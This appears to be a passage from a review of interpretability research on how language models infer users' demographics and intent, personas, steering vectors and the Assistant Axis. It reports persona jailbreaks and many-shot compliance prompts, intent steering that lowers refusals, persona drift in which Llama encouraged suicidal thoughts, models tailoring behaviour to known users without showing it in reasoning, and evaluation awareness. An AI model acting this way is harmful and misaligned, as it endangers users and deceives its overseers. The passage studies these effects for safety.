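*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately a language model infers users' demographics, using real conversations whose participants had reported their own. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model than those in the paper's other experiments, inferred seven attributes from each of about 7,500 conversations. For five of the seven, it was right less often than always guessing the most common group would have been. It was right more often only on gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). On education, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the most common group.

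Probes on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 did little better. When the researchers balanced the data between two groups, the best probes scored around 70, compared with about 50 for guessing. The higher scores from Belief Self-Distillation are compatible with this result because those probes predicted the model's answers, while these predicted the user's actual attributes. A single conversation may contain few clues to the user's age or religion. A language model will still produce a belief when asked, but it may mostly reflect the model's default user.

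Belief Self-Distillation gives some idea of who the default user is. The user vectors for different conversations point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their common mean. When the researchers decoded that mean, the result for all three models was a man from Europe with a middle income, no strong politics, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence. The default also depends on which conversations were averaged, so it isn't purely a property of the models.

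### Effects on answers

Language models infer demographics poorly, so these inferences may have little effect on real users. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this in the same 2026 study by adding questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the groups furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, the groups furthest apart received different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50.

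Llama's salary recommendations varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000, mainly because of the topic. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. On one of the two datasets, a regression on topic and other features of the conversation and its author explained 78% of the variance in its recommendations, and the topics were the strongest predictors.

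Conversation topics can create differences between groups even if the model doesn't infer users' demographics. Younger users talk about job searches more often, and the model recommends lower salaries in those conversations, so younger users can receive slightly lower figures without the model inferring their age. In the outputs, this looks the same as a model inferring that users are young and recommending less because of it.

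The same ambiguity affects a result for GPT-5. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked it to choose between stereotypically male and female occupations for users whose stored profile mentioned only a sport. With male-associated sports, it recommended the male-stereotyped job 82.7% of the time. The figure for female-associated sports is 62.5%, but the study describes this figure inconsistently. In the text, it is the share of male-stereotyped jobs, which makes the effect about 20 percentage points. A chart caption implies that it is the share of recommendations that matched the stereotype, which would make the effect about 45 points. Either way, the sport affected the recommendations, although GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But a sport might also suggest a career for reasons unrelated to gender, and nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-5's hidden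 states to check whether it inferred the user's gender.

In models with public weights, researchers can look directly for a link between a model's internal representation of the user and its answers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. A signal in the hidden states tracked the change in the models' recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, often more effectively than instructing the model to ignore demographics. This is better evidence that a model uses an inferred attribute than a difference in answers alone, though the highest correlation is a poor guide to the typical one.

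Conclusions about personalization and bias can also depend on which cue conveys the user's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found this when it compared first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as cues for the same identity. A test based on names therefore can't replace a test based on how people write.

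Most of the evidence from the newest models concerns a different kind of knowledge about the user, namely who the user is. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the identities of 280 users through email addresses and memory files, then set them unrelated tasks. When the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 points less confident. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

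In the main experiment, a judge found explicit references to a recognisable user in the models' reasoning in only 0.84% of trials. So current large models adjust their behaviour to who the user is, and their reasoning often won't reveal it. But these models received a name and recalled what they knew about it, rather than working out an attribute from scattered clues. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models use information about a user than that they infer it.

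### How far users resemble add-k

A language model's estimate of its user shares some features with the estimate of k. Cues shift the user estimate in a predictable direction, and in Llama the effect of stereotyped items grew over the conversation, as expected if evidence accumulates. Researchers can also change the output by moving the estimate. Intermediate values work to some extent. A moderate push along the status direction gave moderate prices, much as blending two task vectors made the add-k network add an intermediate number.

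It is harder to judge how much each piece of evidence should count. Suppose that a user who says "I am white" is 1,000 times as likely to be white as Asian, and that each stereotypically Asian item is twice as likely to come from an Asian user. Six independent items would multiply the odds that the user is Asian by 64, which still leaves odds of about 16 to 1 that the user is white. The six should count for even less in practice because real items aren't independent. People who like miso soup often like sushi too, for example. On these invented but plausible figures, Gemma's probe should not have favored the stereotyped group. Either Gemma gives stereotypes too much weight relative to plain statements, or the probe's output isn't a probability that Gemma assigns.

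Counts of flipped predictions are a poor measure of how much weight a model gives a word, because a prediction flips only when the odds cross a boundary. In *What gives you away*, adding a luxury word such as "five-star" changed the inferred socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs of prompts, while adding a budget word such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. Luxury words might be stronger evidence, but the same pattern would appear if both kinds of word had equal weight and the initial estimate was closer to the upper boundary. Measuring the change in log odds would distinguish between these explanations.

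Unlike an add-k sequence, a person has many hidden attributes at once, and they are correlated. Learning that a user has a high income should raise the probability that the user went to university, so some of the 37% movement in Llama's other answers may be sound inference. Some of it may be an accident of how the directions overlap. Yan, Wu and Le found that when several cues appear together, their internal signals largely combine, but the changes in output don't simply add up. Their success at removing one attribute's influence while leaving the others intact depended heavily on the model and the attribute. The geometry may also be more complicated. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* describes users' knowledge, intent, emotions and beliefs as occupying subspaces of several dimensions, whereas offsets in the simplest add-k network needed only a line.

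Researchers would need to know how much a model's belief about a user's education should change when its belief about the user's income changes to tell sound inference from accident. They can compute the exact posterior for dice but not for users, so the nearest substitute is to check calibration. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of users should be women across all the conversations in which it gives a 70% chance that the user is a woman. Researchers can check this using conversations with self-reported demographics, and the check could expose a model that relies too heavily on stereotypes. It can't show whether 70% was the right estimate for a particular conversation, because a model that ignored every clue and always reported the overall share of women would also pass.

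## Personas implied by a prompt

If a user pastes in a pirate's letter and asks who wrote it, a chatbot should infer that the writer was a pirate and answer in its usual voice. If the user asks for the letter's next paragraph instead, the chatbot should write like a pirate. Both tasks require the chatbot to infer the persona, but only the second requires it to adopt that persona. This distinction doesn't arise for the small transformers trained on dice and add-k, because they only continue the sequence.

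A large language model can recognize that a text is out of character for it without adopting the text's persona. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 instructions, such as to be a librarian, a pirate or a dragon. The model then read the summaries, either as the plain Assistant or under one of the same instructions, and answered whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. When the reading persona matched the writing persona, the probability averaged 0.78. The same network had written every summary, so "yes" was always literally true, but its answers varied with the personas.

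The effect of a prompt therefore depends on whose persona it gives evidence about. Opinions that a user quotes from a friend are evidence about the friend, but opinions in the chatbot's own earlier turns are evidence about the chatbot's persona. In the second case, a model trained to predict text should tend to keep expressing similar opinions.

### One equation for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues studied the second case, using question-and-answer prompts in which the persona's answers appear as the chatbot's own. The five main personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning, all improbable for a chatbot at first. Each persona answers "yes" to half of its 1,000 questions and "no" to the other half, so the model can't match it by repeating one word. In some runs, the researchers also steered the model by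 adding a persona vector, multiplied by m, to the hidden state at one layer.

Bigelow and colleagues' equation for the combined effect starts with b, the log prior odds of the persona against its opposite, and adds the evidence from the examples. They assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log likelihood for each answer that doesn't fit it. Every answer in the context fits the persona, so only its opposite loses log likelihood, and the evidence for the persona would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples.

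Earlier studies of long prompts had found slower growth, in which the nth example adds about A/n^α to the evidence. For α below 1, the sum over N examples is approximately

A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α)

The constants in front combine into one, γ, so the evidence becomes γN^(1−α).

Steering supplies the last term. Suppose the log odds depend linearly on how far the hidden state lies along the persona vector. Adding m times the vector then changes the log odds by a·m, whatever the context contains. The constant a depends on the length of the vector. The full equation is

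log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability that the next answer fits the persona is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). An earlier equation in the paper has inconsistent signs, but this final form follows from the derivation.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence from N examples is √N. Without steering, the log odds reach zero after 36 examples, and beyond that the persona is more likely than not. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this threshold to 16 examples.

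| Examples | p without steering | p with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The same steering has almost no visible effect on an empty context but raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.50 after 16 examples. Someone who tested the steering vector only on short prompts could easily conclude that it was harmless. The number of examples that steering replaces also depends on the prior. It replaces 20 here, but it would replace 36 with b = −10, moving the switch from 100 examples to 64, and eight with b = −3, moving it from nine examples to one.

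In general, the switch comes at

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues compared these predicted switch points with the ones they observed in Llama and found a correlation of 0.97. Switch points are harder to predict than the full set of probabilities, where the correlation was 0.98, because many of those probabilities are close to 1. The equation also did well on other models. For Gemma-2-9B, both correlations were 0.97, and for Qwen-2.5-7B, they were 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the switch points. Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples, and the correlation for its probabilities was still 0.98.

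### How general the equation is

The researchers fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model, using 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. They tested the equation by holding out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time. This test shows that the equation can fill gaps between fitted strengths, but not that constants from one persona or model would work for another. Each average covers 100 different prompts, and the equation fits these averages better than it fits individual answers.

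The equation works only under certain conditions. It treats a persona as one side of a two-way choice, so it cannot represent a third character. Very strong steering pushes the answers towards an even split between "yes" and "no", however many examples the context contains. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model might represent the persona nonlinearly or not at all, or that their method might have failed to find the right vector.

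The words "prior" and "evidence" are also an interpretation. The equation is a logistic regression with two inputs, and it would fit any network that added both influences along one direction before choosing an answer. The equation also equates the model's belief in the persona with the probability of a matching answer, although the two-persona example kept them separate.

Any such constants seem unlikely to carry over to new settings. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured the shift in the log odds between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after some post-training. They then calculated a gain for each attribute and type of question, the factor by which post-training multiplied the shift.

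In OLMo-3, separate gains predicted the answers to new questions better than one common gain. The improvement was modest, with the typical error falling from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds, but it held in every check. Gains taken from the other models and rescaled by one constant predicted worse than a common gain in 40 of 42 transfers between models, significantly so in 29. When the wording of the prompt changed, gains fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt had a smaller effect, and the old gains often remained useful.

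Comparing the fitted numbers would have hidden this problem. The old and new gains correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across wordings, mostly because they shared a large average. Removing the average lowered the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63. These gains are not the constants in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, so the evidence is indirect. Still, a persona effect that is predictable in one model with one wording may have to be measured again in another model.

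### Three personas inside a language model

Yan and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a counterpart of the triangle they had found in the dice network. Their prompts list first-person statements by a psychopath, a science enthusiast or an agreeable person, then end with the cue "Another statement about myself:". Because the model has to continue the list, inferring the writer's persona and taking it on amount to the same task.

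The researchers read the hidden state at the end of the cue. The cue is identical for all three personas, so any difference must come from the statements before it. For each persona, the average state after 128 statements defines one corner of the triangle. They then described the states for new lists as mixtures of the three corners, with coefficients that sum to one. For lists of psychopathic statements, the averages were as follows:

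| Statements | Coefficient for the psychopath | Variance explained by the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72% |

This is the most direct link between the toy networks and a language model, since it applies the same method to both. But the rise from 1/3 to 0.95 is less informative than it looks, because the method largely determines both ends. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so every coefficient must be 1/3. The corners are averages over lists of 128 statements, so new lists of that length should be close to a corner as long as the hidden states are reasonably consistent. When Yan and colleagues rebuilt a corner without one of its three lists and then measured that list, its coefficient averaged 0.94.

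Between the two ends, the coefficient rises more slowly than one would expect of a posterior. Suppose each statement is three times as likely to come from the psychopath as from either of the others. After four statements, an ideal reader who started with equal probabilities for all three would give the psychopath a probability of 81/83, or 0.98, whereas the coefficient was 0.50. The factor of three is invented, and nobody can calculate the true posterior for these lists, but even a factor of 1.5 would give 0.997 after 16 statements, when the coefficient was 0.60.

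Another experiment, in which Yan and colleagues mixed psychopathic and scientific statements in lists of 32, supports the same conclusion. The psychopath's coefficient followed the share of psychopathic statements almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.985. The researchers compare the hidden states for these mixed lists with the interior of the triangle in the small networks, where a position between corners represents uncertainty. But a reader who believed that one of the three characters had written the whole list would usually be almost certain which one it was. With 24 psychopathic statements, 8 scientific ones and the same factor of three, the odds for the psychopath over the scientist would be 3¹⁶, or about 43 million to 1. One would expect a straight line if the hidden state held an average of what the statements were about, or an estimate of one person who has both traits.

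Averaging would also explain where the triangle appears. The researchers report the layer with the clearest separation, the sixth in Llama and the first in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They point out that a single attention layer can pool a list of statements into a summary. A classifier that counted words could probably also separate statements about getting ahead from statements about science, so the baseline for this test may be high.

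The evidence connecting the triangle to behaviour comes from a five-persona version that uses the question-and-answer format of Bigelow and colleagues. In Llama, the coefficient for the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7. Its correlation with the log odds of a matching answer was 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen. The coefficient and the log odds both rise as examples accumulate, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither affected the other.

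Yan and colleagues did not intervene on the language models' hidden states. Bigelow and colleagues did, but they inferred the model's belief from its answers rather than reading it from the hidden states. Nobody has yet overwritten the three coefficients in a language model and checked whether its answers shift by the expected amount, as Yan and colleagues did for dice.

### The persona selection model

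In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic extended this way of thinking from prompts to training, in a proposal they call the persona selection model. *R²A* (2026), which attributes the proposal to Marks, Lindsey and Olah, summarizes it as the view that training on text enables a language model to simulate many personas, and that post-training and the context together shape the one it expresses.

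The proposal describes the Assistant as a distribution over characters. Training on text supplies the prior. Each post-training example is evidence that increases the weight of characters who would have given that answer and reduces the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, which the context of each conversation conditions further. On this account, a prompt containing a long run of examples in which the chatbot complies with harmful requests works as a jailbreak because it is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

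Latent-parameter inference also offers a possible explanation for why language models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations. If nobody asked for the security holes, a malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to have written the code, so training raises the probability the model assigns to malicious characters. When researchers changed the requests in the training data to ask for insecure code explicitly, the wider malice did not appear, because the same code was no longer evidence of bad character.

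*R²A* writes the idea as a formula, which in simplified notation is

p(response | context) = ∫ p(response | z, context) × q(z | context) dz

where z is the persona. This has the same form as the posterior predictive distribution, with an integral in place of the sum. *R²A* presents it as a description of behaviour and doesn't require the network to have separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out. The formula is also very permissive. Nearly any behaviour fits it for some choice of z, and nothing in it requires q to follow Bayes' rule. The claim that researchers can test is that the values of z are characters a model learned from text and that post-training mostly chooses among them.

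Some evidence supports the claim that pretraining supplies a character and post-training selects it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chatbot, so post-training had kept these directions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, they scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for ordinary training, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, as expected if the claim is right.

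*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that post-training only changes how strongly a persona is expressed. Measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest that this change is separate for each attribute. The first stage of post-training in OLMo-3 amplified the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

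A small experiment by G. is relevant to the claim that context further conditions the model's distribution over personas. G. instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and asked it in each role about looking at the stars. G. then fed each answer back to the model, under either the original instruction or an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and recorded the surprise at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the assistant instruction as under the original one. The gap had narrowed by token 80. G. speculates that the model starts with most of its probability on the Assistant and shifts it to the role as in-character text accumulates.

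The curves fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because they show the average surprise over all tokens so far. If only the first five tokens were unusually surprising and the model then adjusted completely, the gap in the running average would still shrink slowly, and at token 80 it would be a quarter of its size at token 20. The surprise at each separate token would show how fast the model adjusts. Another possibility to check, especially with only one question and three roles, is that the text simply gets easier to predict as its vocabulary starts to repeat.

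### The Assistant Axis and persona drift

If the Assistant is one region in a space of characters, researchers should be able to find that region in the hidden states. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, searched for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the hidden states over the answers.

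These averages varied most along a direction that was very similar in all three models. Evaluators and reviewers were at one end, and bards, tricksters and ghosts were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the end of this direction, next to the evaluators, but was well inside the range on each of the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average hidden state of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles. This axis points roughly along the direction of greatest variation.

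Steering along the axis changed which identity the models claimed. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and less often when the model was steered towards the Assistant.

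The axis is also meaningful in base models, which only continue text and have had no post-training. This supports the persona selection model. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from post-trained chatbots and used it to steer the base models those chatbots were built from. Continuations of "My job is to" then described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Much of the Assistant persona seems to come from helpful human characters in the training text.

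The researchers then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. During coding and writing tasks, the models stayed near the Assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved away from it, a shift Lu and colleagues call persona drift. In one case, Llama drifted over a long exchange with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

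Distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers only moderately well. Qwen first answered an unrelated question in some role, and the position of that answer on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often Qwen answered a harmful question in the next turn. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the outcome depended on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, and identifying the persona it has taken on requires other directions.

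Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only 10% of the variance in its movement since the previous turn. Although drift looks like the gradual accumulation of evidence, this result fits that account poorly. If each message added to a running total, the latest message should predict how far the model moves, and the model's position should depend on the whole conversation. In a conversation with Qwen as an insider-trading broker, a few ordinary requests for explanations brought the model back towards the Assistant. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

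This doesn't rule out accumulation, because a user's tenth message reflects the previous nine and so carries information about the whole conversation. The researchers also measured position on the axis over the tokens of the model's reply, so a consoling reply and a reply about code may differ in position because of their content, even if the persona is the same. A better test would end many different conversations with the same message and compare the replies.

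The model's own replies also become part of the context, but for an ideal predictor they don't reinforce drift on average. In the two-persona example, an answer drawn from the model's own prediction raises the probability of persona A from 0.05 to 0.095 with probability 0.42 and lowers it to 0.017 with probability 0.58, so the average stays at 0.05. The probability can still move far from 0.05 in a single conversation. But if conversations consistently drift in one direction, the cause must be something else, such as the users' messages or a flaw in how the model updates.

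To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues set a lower limit τ on the hidden state's position along the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length one, and the position h·v falls below τ, they replace the hidden state h with

h + (τ − h·v)·v

Otherwise they leave it alone. Applying this to several layers at once reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance across four tests of ability. Related persona vectors might serve as monitors. However, none of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and Lu and colleagues doubt that a single line captures the whole Assistant persona. On real chats, all the role directions together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in the hidden states.

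### What a persona may leave out

Marks, Lindsey and Olah don't know how complete the persona selection model is. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own, so understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict the chatbot's behavior. At the other extreme, the network has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. In one intermediate case, a network trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. It would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas had that aim.

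In one test, a user's message announces a coin flip that will decide between a task Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to reject, then stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. It is hard to tell whether the network itself acquired the preference or the Assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes.

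In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) challenge the idea that the Assistant is just one character among many. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. In post-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they read text from elsewhere. In a controlled comparison, five models answered the same 20 prompts and then read all the answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference.

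The effect persisted when all five models were told to be a pirate. Whether a model wrote an answer can therefore change how the answer affects it, even when the persona is the same. A pure simulator that tracked only which character was speaking would not be expected to show this difference. The effect was strongest for the default Assistant. It was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and grew with model size.

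G. found another sign of the Assistant's special position in the authorship experiment. When Llama played a pirate or a dragon, it was more likely to claim to have written a text if it was less uncertain about the text in that persona than as the Assistant. G. then replaced the Assistant in this comparison with each of 22 other personas. The Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive personas Llama played, but it was a poor one for personas close to the Assistant.

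All of this can be explained without a hidden agent behind the Assistant. G. and Lindsey trace part of the entropy effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. Even a base model becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens, and a model's own text contains few tokens that are surprising to it. Post-training may have amplified this mechanism. Defenders of the persona selection model could add that a model's own phrasing is the best available evidence that its Assistant is speaking.

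Other results from the same study are harder to describe in terms of persona alone. When a post-trained model answers an open-ended request, its topic is largely fixed before it writes the first word. When the researchers began the reply on a different topic, the model's output entropy rose. Either topic would be in character for a helpful Assistant, so the persona doesn't determine which one the model was about to write about.

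## Intentions and hidden goals

Knowing someone's persona doesn't settle what they want. Suppose a travel company's chatbot receives a request to continue a story about a jewel thief. The user wants an ending for the story, and the thief wants a necklace. The exchange may also have a purpose that nobody mentions, if the company is testing the chatbot before launch. The company's written instructions may tell the chatbot to promote its tours. Finally, training may have left the chatbot with a goal of its own, such as keeping users talking. All five could be called goals, but they reach the model in different ways:

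| Goal | In the example | Varies between contexts? | How the model gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent | An ending for the story | Yes | Estimates it from the user's messages |
| Character's goal | The necklace | Yes | Estimates it from the story |
| Purpose of the situation | Testing the chatbot | Yes | Estimates it from the wording and content of the prompt |
| Instructed goal | Promoting tours | Yes | Reads it in the instructions |
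| Trained goal | Keeping users talking | No | Already has it in its weights |

The user's intent fits the definition of a latent parameter well, since it shaped the messages and a reader can estimate it from them. The thief is fictional, so the writer's idea of the thief shaped the story, but a reader can still estimate what the thief wants. The purpose of the situation also fits, because people who write tests tend to word their prompts differently from people who need help.

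An instructed goal isn't latent for the model, because the model can read it, even if the user can't. What the company meant by a vague instruction would still be latent. A trained goal doesn't meet the definition either, because it shapes what the model writes but didn't shape the context, apart from the model's own earlier replies. The rest of the context is therefore not evidence about the goal. For an outsider who studies the model's outputs, however, a trained goal is a latent parameter.

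### What the user wants

A chatbot may refuse a request because of what the user might do with the answer, so its estimate of the user's intent should affect how often it refuses. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* tests this in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave the model harmful requests from a standard test called StrongREJECT. They edited its user vector, as in their other experiments, to change the user's intent from "adversarial" to "benign" while keeping the requests the same.

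| Change to the hidden state | Requests refused | Specificity of the answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.86 |
| Intent, from adversarial to benign | 62% | 3.30 |
| Gender, from female to male | 87% | 2.06 |
| Random directions (average of three) | 87% | 2.66 |

Editing the intent lowered refusals by 36 percentage points, but random pushes of the same size lowered them by 11, so about 25 points depend on the direction of the push. Random pushes also produced more than half of the rise in specificity, so part of the change is a general effect of disturbing the network. Stronger pushes towards benign intent didn't bring refusals down to zero, which suggests that refusals also depend on the request itself.

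The direction may represent more than intent, just as a direction for wealth may partly represent luxury goods. A model presumably judges a user's intent largely by what the user asks for, so the push could make it treat the request as less harmful, regardless of what it believes about the user. The gender control doesn't rule this out, because gender has little to do with harm. A better control would compute the direction from pairs of conversations that contain the same request but differ in the user's intent, such as a question about poisons asked by a worried parent and by someone with a grudge.

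The direction is also nearly the same as the directions for trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, and a conversational rather than hostile style, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 among the four. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refusal depends on some broad judgement about the user or the request, but weaker evidence that it depends on intent specifically.

Without any editing, a prompt's position along the intent direction predicted whether Llama would refuse it, with an AUC of 0.94 on 390 prompts. A classifier that used only the text might do as well. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that word counts alone separated harmful from harmless instructions in a different collection, with an AUC of 0.993.

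*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) comes closer to the control that the refusal experiment lacks. Users share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either appreciation or criticism. The final message is identical in both cases, and only an earlier clause reveals which they want. Kwon tested probes on phrasings absent from their training. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe identified the intent every time by the 24th layer, while a classifier based on word counts scored 48%, about chance.

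Kwon then removed the stated preference and left only a hint. A birthday present for the sender's mother implies a wish for appreciation, and a piece for a portfolio implies a wish for criticism. Across six models, the probes were right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier using word counts. In Garg's terms, the probes closed 63% to 86% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy. The baseline is probably too low, because a text classifier with information about what portfolios are for would beat one using only word counts. Probes trained on warm messages still scored 63% to 83% on neutral ones, so they were not relying on warmth alone.

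The models didn't always act on the intent that the probes could detect. When users wanted appreciation, three of the six models held back unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time. Steering raised this to between 85% and 98%. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering with the difference between average hidden states at the 24th layer failed, and Kwon had to use a probe's weights at a later layer instead. At the strength that worked, steering could also override an explicit request.

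Kwon's design isolates intent better than the refusal experiment does, but the models use intent inconsistently. Neither study measures how the models' estimate of intent changes as evidence accumulates. One clause is enough to settle what the user wants, just as a single example pair is enough to determine k in add-k.

### What a character believes

To predict what a character will do, a reader needs to know what the character wants and believes. In a story that psychologists use to test children, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally wants the marble, so she will look in the basket, where she wrongly believes it is. Studies of how language models handle such stories have focused on what the character believes.

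In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They then asked what Carla believes her container holds. Their experiments suggest that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story, then answers in two steps. Carla and her container both came second, so the model first uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink, "second drink". It then looks up the drink with that label and finds "coffee".

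The evidence comes from copying hidden states between stories. In the original story, beer was the first drink mentioned but not the right answer. In another story, tea was the first drink mentioned and also the right answer. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the tea prompt into the end of the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as one would expect if the state contained the answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". At those layers the state must therefore have held something like "first drink" instead of the name of a drink. The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly beforehand.

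This differs from the dice network, in which each possible value of the latent parameter had its own fixed vector. Averaging hidden states over stories in which a character believes "coffee" could reveal nothing at the end of the prompt until the last third of the network, even though the model had already identified which drink was relevant.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested whether this kind of machinery is specific to minds. They compared false beliefs with two other kinds of outdated record: a photograph taken before an object moved, and a copy of a list in a computer program, which keeps its old values when the original list changes. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, much the same attention heads detected in all three cases that the record no longer matched the facts. The heads' effects correlated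 at 0.76 to 0.90 between tasks. Later heads then retrieved either the old value or the current one.

Sahin and colleagues confirmed the overlap by computing directions from each task and adding them to 22 of these heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. Compared with random directions, the direction from belief stories moved the log odds towards the other answer by 20.9, the one from photographs by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. The directions transferred less strongly to the other tasks. On questions about code, for instance, the direction from belief stories had 36% of the effect of the direction from code.

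So the model does estimate what a character believes and uses that estimate in its answer, but it seems to treat a false belief largely as another outdated record. The estimate still counts as a latent parameter, because a latent parameter doesn't have to be a mental state. It is less clear how reliable such estimates are. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes on two models with about 7 billion weights. The models' representation of what was actually true was fairly stable, but their representation of characters' beliefs shifted with changes in wording that should have made no difference.

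### Whether the situation is a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards, which would make the results misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested.

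To find out whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, researchers have applied the usual method of taking the difference between its average hidden states on tests and on ordinary requests, as in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). That difference may instead reflect how tests are written, since many are multiple-choice questions, which users seldom send to a chatbot.

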